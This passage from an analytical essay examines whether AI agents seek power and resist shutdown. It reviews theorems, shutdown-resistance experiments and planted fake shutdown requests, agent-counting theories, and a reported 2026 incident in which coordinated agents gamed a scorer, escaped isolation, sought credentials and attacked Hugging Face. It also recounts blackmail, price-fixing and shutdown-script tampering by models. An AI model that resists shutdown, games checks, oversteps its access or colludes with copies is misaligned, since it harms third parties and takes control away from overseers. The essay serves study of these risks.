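The theorems count every rearrangement of a goal, including ones that would have made the agent fail in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, leave those out. They assume the agent learns a goal that works like a reward function, and define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which its behaviour in training was optimal. For example, in the training levels of the video game *CoinRun*, the coin was always at the end, so getting the coin and reaching the end were both compatible goals.

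The agent then faces a new situation in which it can either shut down or carry on. Rewards for states that never came up in training don't affect whether a goal is compatible, so we can rearrange them freely. If shutdown is best under a compatible goal, we can swap its reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting. The agent gets the reward for shutdown only once but can get the reward for the other state repeatedly, so after the swap it does better by carrying on. If there are n states like this, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown under at least n out of every n + 1 compatible goals.

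A state qualifies only if the agent is patient enough that its expected number of visits to the state, with later visits discounted, is more than 1. For a state that takes k steps to reach and where the agent can then stay, this number is γ^(k−1) / (1 − γ). States up to 22 steps away therefore qualify at γ = 0.9, but only states one step away qualify at γ = 0.5.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume, among other things, that the agent's goal is chosen at random from the compatible set and that nothing it saw in training is reachable from the new situation. The assumption of a random goal is doubtful. When researchers moved the coin in *CoinRun*, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. This was the wrong goal, but it was a simple one that had worked throughout training, not an arbitrary rearrangement of rewards.

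The assumption about reachable states fails if the robot is halfway down the hall when someone turns its dial to "shutdown". The door no longer locks behind it, so it can return to the junction and the station. It has often been in both places with the dial at "shutdown", and its behaviour there limits which goals are compatible. Suppose that what it learned for "shutdown" amounts to a random value between 0 and 1 for each of the three destinations, received on arrival. Of the sets of values that would make it go left from the junction, as it did in training, about 68% also send it back from the hall to the station. The others send it on to a coloured room because that is closer. So most compatible goals favour shutdown here. The calculation is rough, and it assumes that the network uses such values at all.

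The unused "green" setting fits the theorem much better, because training doesn't constrain any of its rewards. If the green member has a goal, and if that goal is random and gives enough weight to later rewards, it will probably favour staying out of the station.

### What would help and what an agent will do

Thorstad distinguishes "Goal Realization", the claim that power would help with most goals, from "Goal Pursuit", the claim that most agents will seek it. The first doesn't imply the second, and the argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The theorems cover avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, so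 they don't prove this prediction. As Thorstad points out, an agent could want more power in the formal sense because it wants to benefit humanity or save the whales.

Thorstad's objection assumes an agent with several goals, so its force depends partly on whether the policy is one agent or a family of agents. Take the robot with the sticking red door, which succeeds 60% of the time at "red" and 90% at "blue". It could knock down a wall, which would let it into the red room every time but permanently block the blue room. If the policy is a family, the red member will do whatever helps it reach the red room, including knocking down the wall, because it gains 0.4 and loses nothing it cares about. A single agent told "red" might also care about later instructions and expect "red" and "blue" equally often. Knocking down the wall would then lower its average success on each later instruction from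 0.75 to 0.5. If it expects at least two more instructions, that loss outweighs the 0.4 gain, and it will leave the wall alone.

A single agent that cares only about its current instruction would knock down the wall just as the red member would. To leave the wall alone, the network must also care, at the same time, about other things that removing the wall would damage, so being one agent isn't enough. Robbing a bank would harm other things Thorstad cares about, such as fairness and the law, whereas the robot's only other aims are to reach other rooms. A member whose instruction included "and don't damage the building" would also leave the wall alone, however few errands lay ahead.

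Having many aims can also make an agent seek more power. Suppose fetching a master key lowers the robot's chance of success on the current errand by 0.05 but raises it by 0.02 on every later one. The red member has no use for the key. A single agent that cares about all its instructions will fetch it if it expects three or more further errands. Unlike knocking down the wall, fetching the key doesn't conflict with any of the agent's other aims.

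## Whether the risk needs a goal that lasts between instructions

A network can have a reason to seek power even if no goal survives from one instruction to the next. The red member's goal lasted for a single errand, yet it had a reason to guard its dial and to knock down a wall. It had no reason to fetch the master key, though a robot that cared about all its future errands did. Since 2025, AI safety researchers have debated whether goals that last for only one session are enough to make a system dangerous. Much of the debate is about the experiment in which language models got around their own shutdown to finish some maths problems.

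### The shutdown experiment

Schlatter and colleagues ran the experiment at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Each model worked at a simulated command line and ran a command to fetch each problem. Thorstad explains that a model counted as resisting if it answered problems after the one that should have shut it down. It could do this by, for example, rewriting the shutdown script.

As described earlier, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in about nine trials out of ten, and asking them to allow it almost eliminated the resistance in o3 and GPT-5. Grok 4 still resisted in most trials, even when asked to allow shutdown whether or not it interfered with the task. It allowed shutdown in nearly all trials only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

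BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication project, notes that models in the original study also resisted more often when the request to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward for developers, who usually put the rules they most want a model to follow in the system prompt. The request's position may explain why *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, reports resistance rates of up to 97% for models explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

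Thorstad thinks the experiment shows little about catastrophic risk. It covered one task, no model would have done significant harm by carrying on, and most of the resistance that persisted despite a clear request came from Grok 4.

### What happened when the instruction was clearer

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times for each version.

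| Version | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of shutdown | 7% |
| User says a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| User says shutdown outranks everything else, and that the model should comply by asking for the next task | 100% |
| Same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance warning, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

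The 7% figure covers only runs in which Gemini immediately asked for the next task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted everything else as a failure, including attempts to save work or submit answers early, so Gemini did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in all of the other 93%. Their clearest instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. BlueDot found that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts and in none with prompts based on DeepMind's.

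Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of these failures, the reasoning also included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. One author compared Gemini to an escape-room player who hears an announcement that taking the key will end the game early. Most players would assume that the real puzzle was how to take the key and keep playing.

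The last row of the table is the best evidence against a strong standing desire to keep running. A model with that desire should resist shutdown even after finishing its work, whereas a model that only wants to finish would then have no reason to resist. The rows with clearer instructions are less informative because, as the authors acknowledge, a model might mildly prefer to survive and still put its instructions first.

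The clearer instruction both gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply, so it is also unclear which part worked. Palisade's clarified prompts reduced resistance less than DeepMind's when the DeepMind team tried them. The two groups mostly agree about the cause, however. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) also attributes the behaviour to the task and not to a survival drive.

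### Tests on models of 2026

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of newer models in *ShutdownMod*, using recordings of AI agents doing programming work instead of the maths task. They inserted shutdown requests into the recordings and observed how seven models responded. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, six kinds of request, and ten insertion points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 responses. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from the trusted operator.

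Models failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' work. Biyani and colleagues also ran a version with no signatures, and another in which they planted fake shutdown requests in files that the agent had to read. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the highest failure rate:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
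|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 always stopped when it could check the signature on a request to stop, and ignored 23% of real requests when it couldn't. It also ignored nearly all the fake ones, so much of its apparent resistance was probably caution about who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely refused a real request, but almost anyone could have stopped it by leaving a note in a file.

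Doubts about the sender don't explain every failure. In the developers' recordings, 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. Some of these were probably mistakes, since in 18.5% of failures the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. In about a quarter, it said the task came first. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because the budget was running out, it hurried to finish the fix.

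These results fit the DeepMind explanation fairly well, since models that gave a reason for continuing often mentioned their current task. But Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only goals that came from the context, and only how models respond after a shutdown request. Their tests would give a perfect score to an agent that persuaded its operator never to make that request.

### The same means, rediscovered each time

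In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a co-author distinguished between resisting shutdown because it would interrupt the current task and a general tendency towards self-preservation that comes from training. The co-author thought concern for the current task was enough to explain the results, so they were no longer evidence of a general tendency.

A critic replied that this kind of reasoning about the current task was what had worried people all along. Suppose a model gets a different goal in each session and remembers nothing afterwards. Avoiding shutdown and gaining resources would help with almost any of these goals, so a model that reasoned well enough would work this out again each time. Its behaviour would look the same from session to session, so the critic thought the risk didn't require any continuity of goals or sense of identity.

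If the junction robot's dial is at "red" on Monday and "blue" on Tuesday, the member active on each day has a reason to keep people away from the dial. Two short-lived goals thus lead to the same behavior, which an observer might mistake for a lasting desire to be left alone. The critic's argument therefore holds on the family reading, even if each member exists only while its instruction is active.

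The author agreed that this was a crux, but drew a different conclusion. If people can choose the model's goal in each session, they can also choose side constraints, or limits on how it may pursue that goal. For example, they could write in the system prompt that the most important thing is never to do anything the model's creators would disapprove of if they knew all the facts, and that the user's instructions come second. The author thought this would make the worst long-term goals fairly easy to avoid, and expected better models to understand such rules better.

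On this view, a model that adopts whatever goal is in its context is a powerful and dangerous tool, while a model with a goal that carries over between contexts is a dangerous agent in its own right. One suggested way to tell them apart is to add a rule that allowing shutdown always takes precedence. The rule may work on the first model but won't work on one that keeps pursuing some other goal across sessions.

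The critic expected such rules to fix only the behaviour they mention. A rule about shutdown might stop a model from resisting shutdown, but not from reporting its users to the government. Another commenter guessed that a general statement, such as "your real goal is to obey the intent of the user", wouldn't have removed the resistance in the maths experiment. The defender of side constraints agreed, because in such a strange situation the model wouldn't know what the user intended. The concession is significant because a rule against doing anything the creators would disapprove of also relies on the model to work out what people want.

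### What each side has to assume

The critic's argument needs a goal that reaches far enough ahead for power to be useful, but the goal doesn't have to last between instructions. Gallow's milk-fetching agent gains nothing by securing its own survival for a year. An agent given a single instruction to run a factory for ten years might gain a great deal, even if it would forget the factory when the instruction ended. The argument also assumes that the model will seek power once it works out that power would help, and Thorstad questions that step.

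The proposal for side constraints requires the model to obey them in every session where breaking them would be disastrous, even when they make the task impossible. It also assumes that no other aim, left over from training or formed during the session, leads the model to evade them.

The experiments show how hard it is to establish that a constraint always works. A model that fails in 0.3% of sessions still has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so Gemini's perfect score can't rule out that failure rate. Over a million sessions, that rate would mean 3,000 failures. Most would probably be trivial, like finishing an edit after an order to stop, and a company can tolerate many of those. A model that could do something irreversible in one session needs a much lower failure rate, or some protection that doesn't depend on its obedience.

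Separate failures might also add up without a lasting goal. If Monday's red robot copies the master key and leaves it in the hall, Tuesday's blue robot can pick it up and use it. The robots have no common aim, but the second starts with more power because of what the first did.

Grok 4's rate of resistance to shutdown depended on how strongly the prompt worded the request to allow it. Stronger wording would have made no difference if Grok 4 had treated the request as an absolute rule, so the results suggest that a model can weigh a constraint against its task. *Inherited Goal Drift* tested priorities more directly in a simulated investment fund, where agents received a system prompt to maximise profit and then a user message to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 very rarely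 did. If a model follows the user instead, a user could override a developer's constraint just by asking for something else, though this behaviour is hardly a sign of a hidden agenda.

### Constraints over a long session

A model that accepts a constraint at the start may stop following it after hours of work. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using an earlier version of the investment simulation. An agent with a goal in its system prompt traded shares over 30 simulated quarters while receiving news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal. None of these messages contained a direct order to change course. The researchers scored the agent's drift from 0 (no departure from its original goal) to 1.

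When told only that the goal was profit, the four models finished with scores between 0.51 and 0.93. They drifted very little when also told that profit was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore emissions completely. Clearer wording also made a large difference in the shutdown experiments.

In the version described earlier, agents had to return to their main goal after pursuing another for a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did this almost perfectly after more than 90,000 tokens, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler of the same length, the agents drifted much less, so the distance from the original instruction was probably not the main problem. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of these replies. This suggests that the models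 were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones do better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal through 30 quarters of the same pressure. But when models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. A constraint that holds in a fresh session may therefore fail when an agent takes over another agent's unfinished work.

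Drift doesn't necessarily make a power-seeking agent more likely. An agent that can't keep to its instructions for a week may not be able to keep to a plan for taking over a server either. *Inherited Goal Drift* suggests that agents that resist drift could be harder to correct and better at sustained deception. For side constraints, the worst case is an agent that remembers the task but forgets the limits on how to do it. Neither experiment tested this, because the agents had two rival goals rather than a goal and a limit.

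### Aims that come from training

The assumption that nothing else steers the model is false, taken literally. The DeepMind author who used the escape-room comparison said that developers deliberately train models to have aims such as being helpful, and that models try hard to resist user instructions that conflict with those aims. The author also expected models to resist shutdown more if it interfered with a trained goal than if it interfered with a maths task. These aims last between instructions. A model that refuses to help build a weapon in one session will usually refuse in the next, although neither user told it to.

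Arike and colleagues found signs of the same influence. The messages that most effectively drew agents away from their goals appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm. One example was an email explaining how a change of policy would help pension funds. A blunt demand to change the policy worked less well. So an aim that developers added to make a model safer can also make it easier to persuade the model to abandon an instruction.

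Some behaviour is harder to trace to anything developers wanted. In a 2025 experiment by researchers at Anthropic, models worked for a fictional company that planned to replace them, and learned that the executive responsible was having an affair. *The Law of Stop* reports that leading models blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs. A commenter on the DeepMind post quoted a further finding that most models still did so when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would pursue exactly the same aims. An unfinished task cannot explain the resistance in those runs.

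The models gave various reasons. Some assumed that replacing them must be bad for the company, some didn't believe the description of their replacement, and some said outright that self-preservation was critical. The Anthropic researchers couldn't tell how much of the behavior came from a desire to survive and how much came from poor reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. The scenario was highly artificial, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it does count against the idea that a model without a task has nothing to protect.

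### Whether planning can stay in one area

Explicit constraints would matter less if a model only looked for plans of a familiar kind. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue between the researcher Jeremy Gillen and a correspondent called Matt, discusses an AI that can carry out a six-month research project. (Consequentialist reasoning here means choosing actions for their expected results.) Matt thinks such a system could know how to hack into a server for more computing power without considering it as a way to finish the project. It would have learned a large set of research habits that work well together, and hacking would not be among them, so it wouldn't need a rule against hacking.

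Matt's reason is that a system can know about a subject without making plans in it. A model might choose chess moves by looking ahead but choose jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering their effect. The junction robot might likewise plan its route through the building in detail but never think about how its dial works.

Gillen replies that this becomes less likely as a system gets better at research. A good researcher notices what is missing, looks for it, and tries another way if the first one fails. A system that has learned to do this in thousands of situations should be able to do the same when it is short of computing power. Gillen also claims that any original six-month project would include more than ten steps less similar to the training data than hacking a server. Matt has no answer to this, though neither can say how to measure the similarity.

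A system that often lost reward during training for breaking into servers might still avoid plans to hack one, even if it is creative elsewhere. But this training helps only with shortcuts that developers thought of and detected.

Gillen has a separate argument that goals tied to a context are unstable. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, he imagines someone who doesn't pick up free money on Tuesdays because they don't care about money that day. On Wednesday they will be annoyed, and will try to stop it from happening again. This is convincing for a person, who wants money on Wednesday and could still spend what they picked up on Tuesday, but much less convincing for a family of agents with short-lived goals. If the blue member cares only about reaching the blue room today, it has no reason to regret that the robot went to the red room yesterday, or to stop the robot from going there tomorrow.

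The argument therefore works best within a single long task. An agent that repeatedly forgets its project will do it badly, so training on long projects should make the agent's goal steadier for as long as a project lasts, but that alone doesn't give it a goal for the next project.

### A model that asks why it follows instructions

A lasting goal might instead come from the model's own reasoning. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) describes a future agent that is helpful, honest and good at long tasks. To do them well, it has learned to check why it is pursuing each step. For example, it sorts product reviews to evaluate a product, and evaluates the product because the user asked. It could stop there and hand over the results, or the same habit could lead it to ask why it does what users ask, and its instructions don't contain the answer.

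The essay lists several conclusions the network might reach. One is that its only real goal is to follow instructions, which would be the meta-goal of the single-agent reading. Another is that being helpful means following whatever text is in front of it, whether or not a person wrote it. The network might also notice that it pursues different goals in different contexts and decide to combine them into one. In that case, a network that began as a family of agents would have reasoned its way into being a single agent with a goal no user chose.

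However, finding no further reason for a rule isn't a reason to abandon it. Because of the regress about rules and desires, any reasoner has to follow some rules without a further goal behind them. The agent could notice that it does what users ask, and carry on doing so. According to the essay, this may happen, but probably not every time.

The agent's conclusions can affect later sessions only if something preserves them. The essay therefore gives its agent some long-term memory, and suggests that such an agent might protect its new understanding of its goals from further change. An agent without memory would have to repeat the reasoning each session, and could reach a different conclusion.

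The evidence so far is thin. The essay, which covers research up to September 2025, identifies only one study that directly approached the question, which tested whether models of the GPT-4 generation move sensibly between a task and its parts. It also mentions a trial conversation in which Claude Opus 4.1 came up with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals, but one conversation doesn't show what the model would do if it had the means to carry this out.

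Researchers could test the role of memory with existing tools. They could let an agent reason at length about why it follows instructions, save its conclusions in a file, and then give it an unrelated task, with and without access to the file, under a clear rule that shutdown takes priority. If the agent resisted shutdown only when it had the file, they would have found a goal that lasts between instructions, and they could remove it by deleting the file. If it resisted either way, the cause would have to be in the weights or the new task, and deleting the file would not help.

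## Copies of one network working on different instructions

A goal that lasts for only one session would matter much more if thousands of running copies, or instances, of one network pursued it together. Whether instances with different instructions would do so depends on each one's goals, which is a separate question from how many agents there are.

Suppose two instances of the same language model negotiate over a used van. The buyer has told one to pay as little as possible, and the seller has told the other to get as much as possible. The instances have identical weights, but a higher price is a better result for the seller's instance and a worse one for the buyer's.

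Under the family reading, we count member policies, not running copies. If two robots in one building both run the junction network with their dials at "red", the same member policy is active twice, and the family reading doesn't settle whether that makes one agent or two.

### Counting conversations

The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls the things we talk to "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies them with threads, which are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. The negotiators have separate conversations, so on this view they are two agents.

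Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* why he rejects the alternatives. The model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently from one conversation to the next. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one server may handle many conversations at once, and successive replies in one conversation may come from New York, Texas and California. If each server were an agent, the buyer could deal with three different negotiators in one afternoon without noticing.

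Of the existing accounts, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance view, which is similar to the thread view. A virtual instance is one model's processing of one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. If a company switches to a different model partway through a conversation, the same agent continues on the thread view, but a new agent takes over on the virtual instance view.

The argument for counting a replacement model as a new agent is that a language model stores intermediate results as it processes each word, and later steps can use them. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the model began the line and influenced the words that followed. A replacement model would receive the transcript but not those stored results, so it might choose another rhyme, such as "habit". If the same model moves to a new server,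 it can reread the transcript and rebuild almost exactly the same results.

These connections exist only within a conversation. The buyer's instance and the seller's instance share no stored results and affect each other only through the messages they exchange. On both views, they are therefore two agents, and they would still be two even if both were selling vans.

### Counting sets of goals

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) need a way to count AIs for legal purposes. They want the law to deter AI agents directly by threatening resources the agents need, which works only if the penalty falls on the agent that did the harm. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. Such a unit doesn't have to match a model, an instance or a thread, because a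 group of instances may share goals, compete, or do some of each.

In their example, a household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection, and the copies work with other companies' models. If the group steadily pursued one goal, it could count as a single agent despite running on several networks. The van negotiators have opposed goals, so they count as two agents. But if the seller used one instance to write the advertisement and another to answer questions from buyers, both for the same sale, those two might count as one.

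Since nobody can easily see what goals a group of AIs has, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run. These AIs would have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might spend the company's money on something else. Companies whose AIs chose badly would tend to run out of resources. The proposal relies on instrumental convergence, which makes agents easier to deter but also gives them a reason to seek power.

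### Counting characters

The negotiators also share a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models and others acquire one. A model first learns to predict text, which requires it to represent the people and fictional characters in it. Further training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. On this account, the network is something like an author, and users mostly deal with one of its characters.

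Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable profile of broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. An instruction can change the role a model plays without changing its persona. An assistant playing Voldemort on request still refuses harmful requests, though a model pushed much deeper into the character complies with them. The persona is therefore a good candidate for what stays constant when the goal input changes.

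Some evidence suggests that personas correspond to patterns inside the network. In one experiment, researchers had three models play 275 characters and compared each model's internal activity across characters. Four dimensions out of about 4,000 accounted for 70% of the variation in one model, although another needed 19. The main dimension separated the usual assistant from characters such as ghosts and demons. In another experiment, researchers found a signal that tracked a model's preference for a task. When the model played the usual assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but it became strong for phishing when the model played an "evil" persona.

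Beckmann and Butlin derive two more ways of counting from such results. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. The negotiators are two minds, and there would be a third if one of them shifted to a different persona halfway through. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in the running model that produces a persona, wherever that persona is active, so the two negotiators are one mind.

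Beckmann and Butlin accept that it is strange for one mind to have instances that act against each other, but don't think this refutes the view. They say something similar about contradictory beliefs. If one instance hears that the van has new brakes and the other hears that it doesn't, a single mind believes both, much as a person may believe different things at different times. The comparison is less convincing for the negotiation because a person's earlier and later selves don't negotiate with each other. The view also requires personas to occupy distinct regions of the model's activity, and the evidence for that is still partial.

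On the persona selection model, the two conversations in the van example involve one character, the Assistant. But the model isn't a theory of how to count minds, and Loi (2026) explains in *This Is So Claude!* why finding one character doesn't settle how many agents there are. A user can recognise a reply as typical of Claude without knowing whether it came from an individual they have met before, just as a listener can recognise David Gilmour's style in an unfamiliar guitar solo without knowing who is playing.

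| Account | Agents in the van negotiation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thread | Two | The conversations are separate |
| Virtual instance | Two | The stored results are separate |
| Thick identity | Two | The goals are opposed |
| Instance-persona | Two, unless a persona changes | The persona is active in two conversations |
| Model-persona | One | The same mechanisms produce both sides |
| Persona selection model | One character in two conversations | The Assistant's traits shape both sides |

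None of these ways of counting the agents affects the price. Even if the two instances are one mind, the one working for the seller still holds out for a higher price.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has any agency of its own outside the persona. It may be like an author who writes both sides of a quarrel with no stake in it, or like one who steers both characters towards a particular ending. In the second case, the network would have aims of its own, and the negotiators could serve those aims while appearing to oppose each other.

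### "My instruction" and "instructions"

On the single-agent reading, every instance has the meta-goal "my instruction is satisfied", but "my" refers to a different instance each time, so the meta-goal specifies a different outcome for each. This can bring instances into conflict, just as two runners in a race compete because each wants to win. Even instances with identical instructions can conflict. Two robots that have both been told "red" will compete if the red room has space for only one.

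A meta-goal of the form "instructions are satisfied" is impersonal. It doesn't matter whose instructions they are, so every instance ranks the possible outcomes in the same way. Both meta-goals are special cases of

U_i = S_i + w · Σ_{j≠i} S_j

Here S_i is 1 if instance i satisfies its instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight instance i gives to each of the other instances' instructions. The self-referring meta-goal has w = 0. With w = 1, U_i is the total number of satisfied instructions, which is the same for every instance.

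Suppose one robot is told "red", another is told "blue", and there is one spare battery. The battery would raise the first robot's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.7 and the second's from 0.3 to 0.8. Let w be the weight each robot gives the other's success relative to its own. If w is 0, each robot wants the battery for itself, and if w is 1, both want the second robot to have it. The first robot prefers to give up the battery when 0.5w is more than 0.1, which means when w is above 0.2.

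The impersonal meta-goal removes the conflict between instances, but it may not be what users want. If one user asks for a door to be locked and another asks for it to stay open, exactly one instruction can succeed, so the total is 1 either way and neither instance has any reason to argue for its own user. The buyer of the van would probably prefer a negotiator who argued for the buyer. An impersonal meta-goal also gives instances a reason to raise the total by starting thousands of new copies with very easy instructions, which would require more computing power.

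Copies that share a persona can share values, but these values may also refer to the copy that holds them. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Goldstein and Lederman's account, on which models want to be helpful, honest and harmless and also want whatever the prompt tells them to pursue. Both negotiators can want nobody to be hurt in a van with bad brakes, but being helpful usually means helping one's own user, which gives them opposing aims. The instruction may also outweigh the shared values. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to maximise a business's profits, lied in negotiations and colluded with other sellers to fix prices.

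Copies with the same persona can also go wrong in the same way. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to half of a set of test questions, including violent advice and hostility to humans, while models fine-tuned on secure code gave none. The training probably shifted the model's persona, and every copy would have the same fault. If the new persona wanted AI systems to have more power, even copies with opposed instructions would share that goal.

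### When rivals have a reason to cooperate

The price-fixing simulation shows that competitors may cooperate on something that benefits them all. Two robots sent to different rooms could likewise both benefit if nobody could switch robots off. They might still compete for a battery that only one can use. Information is easier to share, because the robot that shares it still has it.

However, helping often reduces the helper's chance of success. Suppose ten robots are heading for ten different rooms, and each can stop to prop open a door. Stopping lowers that robot's chance of success by 0.05 but raises each of the other nine robots' chances by 0.02. If they all stop, each robot's chance rises by 9 × 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.13. But a robot with w = 0 does better by not stopping, whatever the others do. Ten self-referring robots would therefore leave the doors shut, even though all ten would do better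 with them open.

A robot that cares about the others will stop if 0.18w is more than 0.05, that is, if w is above about 0.28. If there are a thousand robots and one open door helps them all, w only has to be above 0.0025. In a large enough group, a very slight concern for other instances can therefore lead a robot to help them at a loss to itself.

Self-referring robots might also cooperate by exchanging favours. Copies of one network have a more unusual reason to cooperate, because they tend to reason alike. A robot might expect the other nine to make the same choice it does, and so compare a gain of 0.13 if all ten stop with no gain if none does. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason, since one robot's choice doesn't cause the others'. Marks and colleagues list coordinating with many copies of oneself among the traits that seldom appear in fiction, so a model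 has few fictional examples to learn from.

### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a case from July 2026 in which many instances acted together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran one internal OpenAI model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

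The test asked each agent to break into a piece of software by using a particular weakness. The test's designers estimate that this was impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they looked for a general way to fool it, although a simpler cheat they had already found would have worked. This search led to the attack, because they hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face.

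METR had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave for taking part, all of whom had joined at the busiest time. Many had several reasons, and the most relevant ones were:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
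| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. About 60 of the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or other agents' records. The interest in infrastructure and credentials comes closest to power-seeking, since these could help agents with many different tasks.

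### Why the agents cooperated

The similarity of the agents' tasks explains much of this behavior. They had many different programs to attack, but a general way to fool the scorer would have helped nearly all of those with impossible tasks, so even agents with self-referring goals had a reason to share what they knew. Some agents also came up with the same methods independently. One set up the main message board without knowing that another had started a different board about five hours earlier. METR also believes that two agents separately invented personal mailboxes.

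METR didn't notice the free-riding we would expect from purely self-interested agents, such as taking information and leaving the burdensome work to others. Agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help the rest. They seem to have had a w above zero.

These sacrifices are weaker evidence that w was large, because many volunteers had little of their budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent with almost no chance of success loses little by helping, so it would help even if w were very small. Another agent had prepared an experiment on the scorer but removed it shortly before submitting its own work, because it judged the information was worth less than the risk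 to its task. The agents' behaviour fits a mixture of the two meta-goals, with their own tasks usually coming first.

The agents' concern for one another may have come from training. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, and several researchers said that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Since nearly all the attackers ran the same model, they would have shared any such habit. But METR's investigation didn't cover training, so it is plausible but unproven that training gave them a shared aim. Such an aim would also be hard to distinguish from a persona that likes to help its peers.

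Imitation probably contributed as well. The share of agents on the message board who took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them found a way in, and new arrivals joined quickly. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The increase is hard to interpret, though, because the discovery also made the attack more likely to succeed, which might have led agents to join even if they ignored their peers.

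The agents sometimes undid each other's work, and some began signing their messages because they worried about impostors. At least one refused to join the attack because it thought the attack was malicious. On the model-persona view, most of the agents could count as branches of one mind, but they evidently didn't assume they could trust one another. Their shared values also did little to restrain them. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions and joined anyway, and METR found none that tried to alert a human.

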